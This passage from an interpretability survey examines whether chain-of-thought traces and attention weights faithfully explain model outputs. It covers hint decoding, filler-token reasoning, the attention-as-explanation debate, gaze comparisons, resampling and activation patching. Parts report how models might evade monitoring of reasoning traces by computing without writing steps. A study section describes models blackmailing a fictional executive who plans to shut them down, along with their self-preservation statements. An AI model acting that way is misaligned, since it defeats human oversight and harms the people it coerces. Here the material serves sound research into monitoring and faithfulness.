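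With easy hints, the result ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and another open model to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With hard hints, it fell close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5, at 0.05. It was highest for Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, but that model had a different type of hard hint. The results broadly support the necessity argument, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show why a model ignores a hard hint. The model might be unable to decode the hint silently, or it might be less likely to use a hint once it has to reason about it.

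They also directly measured how much a model needed written reasoning to decode a hint. The score was the model's accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once, so a model that decodes 90% of hints with reasoning and 20% without scores 0.70. The scores depended on both the task and the model. Most models needed to write out the multiplication of large numbers, and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed to, scoring at most 0.12. A model may therefore be able to use a hint without writing out any reasoning, even if another model has to write it out.

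Yet the models often wrote out the decoding even when they didn't need to. Across all combinations of model and hint type, they followed a hint without mentioning it in no more than 30% of cases, and the rate was no higher when they could have decoded the hint silently. So necessity can't fully explain why these traces were informative. A habit from training also seems to be part of the reason, and further training could change that habit without changing the architecture.

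### What models solve without a trace

The clearest evidence of unwritten reasoning comes from models that write or read meaningless text in place of reasoning steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler, such as a row of dots, between the model's answer and a question that took several steps to solve, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On adding two atomic numbers, DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

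The activations at the dots' positions contain reasoning that isn't in the dots themselves. Brauer and colleagues read these activations with the logit lens, used a language model to interpret the readings, and recovered intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases. For the tungsten question, the intermediate values would be 74 and 6. They also copied the stored information at the dots from one problem into another with a different intermediate value. On simple additions with 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the problem the information came from 13% of the time. Even when that answer didn't come first, it usually rose sharply in the model's ranking.

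At one layer of DeepSeek V3, the attention weight from the answer position to the question also changed, falling from about 16% to 3 or 4%, while 13 to 18% went to the dots. The dots here carried information that the model needed, though an observer might mistake them for attention sinks because they look just as empty.

Filler adds positions but no layers, so the depth limit still applies. In the equation problems, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. This fits the argument that, without writing out its steps, a model can do more in parallel but can't extend a chain of steps indefinitely.

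The amount of work models can do without a reasoning trace is growing quickly. The blog post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete without a trace with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. The best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. This is a marked increase over earlier models, though the estimate is rough because the existing set of tasks has too few long ones for a model this capable.

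Minutes of human work don't measure depth, because a person may spend half an hour looking up facts that a model recalls in parallel. Greater depth may also explain part of the increase, although Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, much of the improvement may come from models doing more with a similar number of steps. OpenAI suggests that the risk of Astra evading monitoring of its traces may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, but more tasks fall into that category as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

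## Whether an attention pattern explains an output

People who see a heat map of attention weights over a film review tend to conclude, for example, that the model called the review negative because of the word "waste". In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether the weights justify such a conclusion, and much of the later work on attention still starts from their dispute.

Both pairs studied recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, each time updating a list of numbers called its hidden state. The networks in these studies read each text in both directions, so the hidden state at any word could hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, with one weight per word, and the network based its answer on that average.

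### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue as follows:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain an output, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
2. If they faithfully explain it, very different weights should also lead to a different output.
3. In recurrent networks, neither is consistently true.
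4. So the weights in these networks do not provide meaningful explanations.

They tested the first premise with two other measures of importance. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the output changes. A gradient estimates how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in the word's input. They compared attention's ranking of the words with each measure's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows average correlations for four of their tasks, with a range where the averages for the two classes differed.

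| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, network that handles each word separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Post about baseball or hockey | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
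| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column suggests the source of the problem. When a network processes each word separately, the attention weight on "waste" applies only to information about that word. In a recurrent network, the weight applies to a hidden state that may also contain information from the rest of the review, but the heat map displays it as if it applied to "waste" alone.

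Kendall's tau also understates the agreement, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose a text has 100 words and only three of them matter. Attention and gradients both rank those three at the top in the same order, but rank the other 97 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs of words, 4,656 involve only irrelevant words, so tau comes out at about 294 / 4,950, or 0.06, even though attention and gradients agree perfectly on the words that matter. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) makes this objection and uses Pearson correlation instead. By that measure, attention and gradients correlated at 0.65 in an ordinary recurrent network on the hospital notes about diabetes.

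Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains their results. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, even though the same noise should have affected all three comparisons. This supports the claim that attention does worse than the other measures, but the low correlations are still not a reliable measure of how badly attention does.

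To test the second premise, they changed only the attention weights in trained networks. First, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. For a negative film review in which "waste" had received a large weight, the typical shuffle changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. Then they searched, separately for each text, for the most different weights that would keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original. These were often nearly as different from the original weights as possible. For the film review, the new weights favoured "was", and Jain and Wallace point out that "waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible for the prediction.

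In one clear exception, changing the attention weights did change the output when a network decided that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words in the notes revealed the diagnosis.

### Weights and the model that learned them

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but criticize how the weights were altered. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights by hand, one text at a time, so they did not show that any network would produce the alternative weights. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, since the average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number.

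Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that the experiments lacked baselines. To test whether the networks needed attention at all, they first trained versions that gave every word the same weight. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for sorting news articles by topic fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights in such a task is bound to make little difference. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, which makes it a better test.

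They then trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without deliberate manipulation. On short film reviews, the copies produced similar weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed considerably between copies, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace engineered less remarkable. But if ordinary copies of a network perform alike and highlight different words, a heat map from one of them is weak evidence of what the task requires.

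To answer their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words. This worked on all four tasks. On film reviews, the second network scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately, but the second network computed its own weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's result may therefore depend on how simple the output is.

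Their last test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows the network's scores with weights from four sources.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the original network | Weights from the second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
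| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights pick out informative words. It performed poorly with the second network's weights, except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the attention weights learned in ordinary training capture something real about the words.

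However, the test shows only that the highlighted words are useful to another network. The original network may not have relied on them, so its weights may still be unfaithful. The test also doesn't show that the second network's weights misrepresent how that network works. The second network may have learned to store information about "waste" in the hidden state at "was" and attended to "was" for that reason. A simple network that receives only the word "was" couldn't use that information.

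Part of the dispute is over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, a rival rationale doesn't refute it. But they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness makes sense if an explanation has to show how inputs lead to outputs in the model as a whole. They also say their own results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful account.

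Other 2019 work by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith falls between the two positions. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports their finding that the words with the highest weights generally influence the output more than those with the lowest. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), combining weights with gradients gave a better ranking than weights alone. Attention weights in these networks are thus of some use as a guide to importance, but worse than measures that are nearly as easy to compute.

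### Different weights with the same output

Some sets of weights are interchangeable as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an attention head reads the words "slow", "dull" and "film". The value vectors of "slow" and "dull" are both (1, 0), and that of "film" is (0, 1). With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the head's output is

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it is (0.9, 0.1) again. Both sets of weights therefore have the same effect on the rest of the model, although one heat map highlights "slow" and the other "dull".

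Different attention weights can give the same output even when the value vectors differ. If three tokens have the one-number values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that such alternatives generally exist when a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for a text of 512 tokens there are at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent ways to change a head's weights without changing its output. Some of these changes may have to be small, because no weight can fall below zero.

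As with the altered weights in recurrent networks, the model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts weights as non-unique only if the head could have computed the alternative from its queries and keys. Some of the 447 directions may not count under that stricter definition.

Even where both patterns are possible, they differ in some respects. The table shows the effect, in the example, of deleting a word and scaling up the remaining weights so that they add to 1.

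| Text | Output with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Output with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| slow, dull, film | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| dull, film | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.89, 0.11) |
| slow, film | (0.89, 0.11) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The two heads give the same output on the full text but depend on different words. Some explanatory claims still hold even when different attention patterns give the same output. "This head drew mostly on the two critical words" is true of both patterns, since the words' combined weight is 0.9 in each. "This output shows that the head relied on 'slow'" is false, because the same output could have come from "dull". "This head, with the weights it had, would have been affected more by losing 'slow'" may still be true, but it is a prediction about a changed text and should be checked by changing the text.

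Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, which leaves what they call effective attention. In the example, both patterns reduce to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. The large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers, one of the attention sinks already described, mostly disappear in effective attention. Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights are never negative and add up to 1.

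This makes the set of weights unique, but not necessarily more faithful. In the example, it splits the credit equally between "slow" and "dull", which erases the difference that appeared when one of them was deleted.

### Attending, copying and depending

The 2019 dispute concerned networks with one layer of attention, but transformers have many. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026) reviews 191 studies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that they still conflict over whether attention weights give faithful explanations. It sorts the studies into those that visualize attention, those that probe it for linguistic knowledge, and those that intervene in the model. Some of the conflict may arise because these methods measure different things, such as what a head attends to, what it copies, or whether the output depends on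 it.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) works out the difference exactly for a small classifier with one layer of attention. In one of its examples, the most important word in a text was "popular" according to the attention weights but "questionable" according to several other methods. An invented example shows how this can happen. The last step of the classifier turns each value vector into a number, positive if it favours a good review and negative if it favours a bad one.

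| Word | Attention weight | Number from value vector | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| questionable | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| remake | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The head attends mostly to "popular", but the total is −0.54, and the classifier classes the review as negative because of "questionable". Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against that classification. The weight on "remake" adds nothing to the score, as with an attention sink.

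Deleting words gives the right answer here. Without "questionable", the other two weights become 0.86 and 0.14 and the total rises to 0.09, so the verdict flips. Without "popular", the total falls to −1.5 and the verdict stays. LIME, a widely used method, does something similar. It replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a score. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for their classifier with one head, on long texts, the score of a word that occurs once is approximately

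score = 1.5 × (weight × number for the word − weight × number for the placeholder in its position)

LIME therefore includes both the copied content and the last step of the classifier. Its result also depends on the placeholder, a problem similar to choosing a neutral mask in preview experiments. The proof covers only one layer, and approximation errors could build up in a deeper model.

For deeper models, researchers have developed methods that trace an output backwards through the layers and divide the credit for it among the input tokens. Unlike attention rollout, these attribution methods also account for values and feed-forward blocks. At each attention head, they must divide credit between the weights and the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that one recent rule, which splits the credit equally, can assign different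 credits for the same function depending on the order of the calculation. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of the three numbers to zero reduces the result from 24 to 0.

You and colleagues also compared this rule with an older one that treats the weights as fixed and passes all the credit through the values. In BERT models that classified film reviews, the older rule agreed better with leave-one-out scores, mainly because of the middle and later layers. In the earlier layers, passing some credit through the weights could help. But the older rule did worse on tests that add or remove many words in order of importance.

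These results suggest that the usual way of giving credit to weights goes wrong in later layers. They don't show that the weights are unimportant there, since the weights still determine which values get through. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because it has the same problem with redundancy as deleting reasoning steps.

Interventions on whole heads similarly show that attention weights do not reliably indicate how much a model depends on a head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that set a head's output to zero and measured how much performance dropped. One 2019 study tested all 144 heads in BERT and found that most contributed very little. The heads with the highest average weights did not necessarily matter most. In another study, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important,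 while heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

Kadem and Zheng note that redundancy complicates these tests too, because another head may do the same job as the one removed. They conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal when researchers test it by intervening. This seems right, although most of the evidence then comes from the intervention.

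*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a language model was told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. When the pressure to produce the forbidden word was high, the average attention weight on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both failures and successes. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. No one could have told from these averages alone whether the model was about to obey. However, they were taken over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

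Attention weights are still used as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and uses its attention to individual sentences to explain the prediction. To support these explanations, the researchers removed the sentences with the highest weights and checked how the predictions changed. This is better than offering the weights alone, but a convincing check would also compare the effect of removing other sentences, since losing any part of a case might change the prediction.

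### Resemblance to human gaze

Another way to defend an attention pattern is to show that it resembles where people look. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used eye-movement recordings of 12 native English speakers, who read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge the sentiment and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find a relation such as who founded what. The researchers averaged the total fixation time on each word across readers and compared these averages with scores from several models.

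For the transformers, they used two kinds of score. One was the average attention weight in the last layer. The other was attention flow, which treats the weights between layers as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the end of the network. The table shows rank correlations with fixation time.

| Source of the score | Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
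| E-Z Reader's simulated fixation times | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| How rare the word is | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BERT, last-layer average | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Small convolutional network, attribution scores | 0.27 | 0.14 |

BERT's attention flow matches gaze about as well as E-Z Reader does, even though only E-Z Reader was designed to imitate readers. But on film reviews, word frequency alone matches gaze about as well. Readers look longer at rare words, so if attention flow is also greater on rare words for some unrelated reason, it will correlate with gaze even if BERT processes sentences nothing like readers do.

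The resemblance was much weaker within a single part of speech. On film reviews, the correlation for attention flow was only 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. So much of the overall agreement probably comes from differences between parts of speech, such as readers looking longer at nouns than at "the". The transformers also did worse than E-Z Reader on words that were hard to predict.

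If the resemblance reflected how BERT performs a task, training it on that task should strengthen its resemblance to people doing the same task. Brandl and colleagues found no such increase. For 48 sentences that people had read both normally and while looking for relations, BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with the normal reading and 0.62 with the relation search. The attention flow seems to match general reading habits better than anything specific to the task.

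They also compared how well each ranking picked out words that mattered to a model. Starting with an empty input, they fed words to a BERT classifier in order of importance and measured how quickly it became confident of the right label. Rankings from two small networks trained from scratch worked best, even though the scores from one of them, a convolutional network, hardly resembled gaze. Rankings from attention flow worked less well. This is not a full test of faithfulness, because a ranking from another network can identify words that are enough for BERT to reach the right label without showing which words BERT normally uses. Still, rankings that matched gaze more closely didn't necessarily pick out more useful words.

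### Programmers and models of code

Comparing model attention with programmers' gaze is harder, because people jump around in code much more than in prose. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recorded the gaze of 25 developers in 92 sessions as they answered questions about short programs, such as whether two threads could block each other forever. Three language models answered the same questions.

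| | Correct or partly correct answers | Rank correlation with developers' gaze |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 39.3% | 0.22 |
| InCoder | 37.7% | 0.20 |
| GPT-J | 36.3% | 0.04 |

GPT-J's attention had almost nothing in common with the developers' gaze, yet its answers were nearly as good as CodeGen's. The developers answered almost 70% of the questions at least partly correctly. InCoder's attention matched a developer's gaze more closely when both were right than when both were wrong, but the other two models showed no significant difference. These models therefore didn't need to match human gaze to perform well, and a match didn't reliably indicate good performance.

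Paltenghi and colleagues got a closer match by predicting where a developer would look next. Their method, follow-up attention, compares which tokens attend to one position in a layer with which tokens attend to another position in the next layer, and links the two positions if the patterns are similar. The three lines it ranked most likely to come next had a 47% overlap with a developer's, compared with 42.3% for predictions based on another developer's session. By rank correlation, however, the predictions based on other developers still matched better, at 0.56 compared with 0.49.

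The method worked best with the earliest layers of CodeGen. Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that predicting developers' gaze may take very little processing, perhaps not much more than identifying each token. This could make the method useful in a code editor, to suggest lines worth reading. But it provides only weak evidence about how the model reaches an answer, since most of the computation happens in later layers.

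### What agreement with gaze can support

People will probably find an attention pattern sensible if it highlights the words they look at, so agreement with gaze is some evidence of plausibility. Even this evidence is indirect, because people asked what mattered in a text might not pick the words they looked at longest.

Inferring faithfulness from agreement with gaze requires two linking assumptions, that gaze shows what readers process and that attention shows what the model uses. It also requires that the model solve the problem the way readers do. The first assumption often fails because of skipping, spillover and mind-wandering. Gaze recordings also introduce errors. Paltenghi and colleagues could not tell exactly which characters a developer was looking at, so they assigned each fixation to all characters within four columns and one line of it.

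A perfect match between attention weights and human gaze could therefore even be a warning sign. Readers often skip very short words, and a model whose attention weights copied that habit would put little weight on "not" in "not slow". If deleting "not" still changed the model's verdict, the weights would understate the word's influence on the model, just as gaze understates its influence on readers.

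Even a perfect record of human processing wouldn't show whether an attention pattern explains a model's output, because it would be evidence about people. The model might reach the same verdict through a different process, and a faithful explanation would then have to differ from the human record.

A model's attention can also resemble human gaze because it was trained to. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, fine-tuned a small language model with an extra penalty whenever attention in its last layer differed from the share of time that programmers had spent looking at each word. On three sets of recordings, the model's predictions correlated with gaze 16% to 467% better than those of an earlier system. This training suits their purpose of predicting where programmers will look, but a developer could use the same technique to make any model's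 attention look more human. The heat maps would become more convincing, but users would still have to change the highlighted words to find out whether the output depended on them.

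## Testing a visible signal by changing it

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a reasoning step or a highlighted word by changing that step or word and running the model again. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they change, how they replace it and which claim they are testing. The table separates four claims about a sentence in a reasoning trace, all of which also apply to an attention weight.

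| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The sentence correlates with the computation | Record both in many traces, without changing anything |
| The sentence influences the answer | Change the sentence and compare the answers |
| The sentence is necessary for the answer | Remove the sentence and everything that could take its place, and see whether the model can still reach the answer |
| The sentence carries the relevant information | Change only that information and see whether the answer changes to match |

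One of these claims can be true while another is false. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide from résumés whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time. But that sentence had almost no effect on the decision, which the earlier reasoning had already determined. The rows of dots that raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations did influence its answers, although they contain no information about the equations.

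### Deleting, replacing and resampling a sentence

Deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace shows whether the model needs it. The model may still have used a sentence it could do without, as with the two steps in the duck egg problem.

Replacing a sentence can test a more specific claim. If a researcher changes "9 eggs a day" to "8 eggs a day" and the model then writes 16 dollars instead of 18, the model used the number in the text. If the model still writes 18, it may not have used the number, or it may have corrected the error.

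In resampling, the researcher cuts the trace off just before the sentence being tested and has the model continue to a final answer many times. The model generates the replacement sentences itself, and the rest of its reasoning can adapt to them.

In an invented example, a trace contains the sentence "Let me convert the number to decimal." A researcher generates 100 continuations with that sentence and 100 with a replacement. The answer 19 appears in 80 of the first group and 35 of the second, a difference of 45 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

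0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.45 ± 0.12

or about 33 to 57 points. This is good evidence that the sentence influences the answer. It also shows that the sentence isn't strictly necessary, since the model reached 19 in 35 continuations without it. The interval covers only the luck of sampling. A different replacement, or the same sentence in another trace, might give a very different result.

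The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of continuations. If only 10 of the replacements differed in meaning from the original, and 4 of those led to 19, the difference would be 40 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 71.

### Thought Anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled every sentence in 20 reasoning traces and compared the results with those of two methods based on attention. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten problems from a standard set of competition mathematics, keeping to ones the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

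For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after it. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, judged by a program that turns sentences into vectors and compares them. Then they compared the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

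importance = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of continuations that give an answer when the sentence is replaced, q is the share when the original sentence is kept, and the sum runs over all answers. If the invented example has only two possible answers, the importance is 0.35 × ln(0.35 / 0.80) + 0.65 × ln(0.65 / 0.20) = 0.48. If the sentence had instead lowered the share from 80% to 35%, the importance would be 0.43. So the measure shows how much a sentence changes the distribution of answers, but not which answer it makes more likely.

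Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model reversed an earlier step, mattered most. Sentences that did calculations made up a third of the text but mattered less. But when the researchers used an older method, interrupting the trace after each sentence and forcing an answer, calculations seemed to matter most. A plan doesn't yet contain an answer, so forcing one right after it leaves out the calculations the plan would have led to.

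In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20, overlooking that the first 6 is 0110 in binary, where the leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a steep rise in accuracy at that sentence. The calculations that followed were mostly a consequence of the plan. In a blog post on the work, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who only read a trace will often miss its most important sentences.

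The second method looks for sentences that later sentences attend to. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, leaving out pairs of sentences that were close together. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.60, though even randomly chosen heads reached 0.45. Sentences that expressed planning, doubt or checking got the most attention. But checking sentences had fairly low importance in the resampling experiment, so a sentence that got a lot of attention didn't necessarily affect the answer.

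Researchers tested whether receiver heads matter by switching off 512 of a model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they switched off the heads with the most concentrated attention, and to 37% when they switched off mostly other heads from the same layers. With 128 heads switched off, accuracy didn't change significantly in either case. This is some evidence that receiver heads matter more than the average head, but it doesn't show whether the sentences they attend to matter.

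The third method, attention suppression, keeps the text intact but stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. The researchers then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later sentence. This comes closer than resampling to measuring the direct effect of one sentence on another, because the text in between stays the same. In the binary-digit problem, they found a link between the decision to recheck the first answer and the later discovery of the discrepancy between 19 and 20. But models don't normally process text with an earlier sentence blocked, so part of the change may be a reaction to that unusual condition.

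The table shows how well the three methods agreed, as average rank correlations over the 20 traces.

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
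| Attention from receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Bogdan and colleagues call the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations are consistently positive but too weak for one method to replace another. A correlation of 0.22 means one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can get, since later tokens divide their attention among more sentences. A heat map from receiver heads may still be a quick way to find sentences worth testing.

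### Replacements that the model would not have written

Replacing a sentence removes the original and adds a new one, which can have its own effect. Suppose the researcher in the invented example had replaced the sentence about decimals with "Bananas are yellow." The model might treat this as a sign that something has gone wrong, and start again or lose track of the problem. If the answer 19 appears in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence, 65 with a natural replacement and 35 with the one about bananas, then only 15 points of the 45-point drop come from losing the original sentence, and the other 30 come from the oddness of the replacement. Reading researchers have the same problem with random-letter masks, which withhold a preview but also slow readers down.

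An unnatural replacement can also hide an effect. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other traces, and the model itself had produced others when resampled at that point.

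Handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated it. In the text right after the insertion, 24 to 28% of the handwritten and borrowed sentences had no visible effect, compared with 11% of the model's own. When a sentence didn't fit, the text that followed often showed no sign of it or quickly overrode it. The model's own sentences may also have had larger effects because they referred to details of the situation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naturalness. Still, a researcher who had tried only handwritten sentences would have wrongly concluded that doubts in the trace make little difference.

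Even with a natural replacement, the model may return to the original idea later. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 continuations with a replacement, the model converts the number to decimal anyway, and it gets 19 in 27 of them. In the other 70, it never converts the number and gets 19 in only 8. Overall, 35% of continuations give 19, but only 11% do when the idea is absent. The 35% figure is the relevant one for judging what changing this sentence does, while the 11% figure is closer to a test of whether the idea is necessary.

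Macar and colleagues resample again whenever the idea reappears, and count how many attempts it takes to get rid of it. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Plans for blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. The models' stated wish to survive therefore doesn't seem to have driven the blackmail, although Macar and colleagues don't consider this definitive, since activations might represent such a motive even if it doesn't appear in the text. The comparison also keeps only traces where an idea stayed away, and those traces may differ in other ways, for instance because the model had already found a different plan.

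### Copying activations between runs

Researchers use activation patching, the method that traced a value through the small lookup model, to find which activations carried the information, which changing the text can't show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes "Paris" a more likely output than "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark.

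The choice of prompts determines what the test can show. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching between them can't show where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching between the first prompt and an Italian version of it would test for that.

Patching also works in two directions. A researcher can copy an activation from an intact run into a damaged one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a damaged activation into an intact run tests whether the original activation is necessary for that answer. The table shows how the results of patching one of two components depend on how the model uses them.

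| Patch to one component | The model needs both | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intact activation into a damaged run | Answer stays wrong | Answer returns |
| Damaged activation into an intact run | Answer breaks | Answer stays right |

A researcher who tries only one direction can miss an important component. Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so a damaged head looked much less important than it was.

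They recommend measuring the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and a patch raises this difference by 2. If the difference started at −1, the probability of the right answer rises from 27% to 73%. If it started at 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. The score difference changes equally in both cases, but the change in probability is about 30 times as large in the first. However, a patch that just disrupts the model can also raise the score difference by lowering the wrong answer's score, and so appear to help the right one.

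An older approach sets activations to zero instead of copying them from another run. This has the same drawback as an unnatural sentence, because zero may be far from the values the model normally computes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, still includes the option but warns of this drawback.

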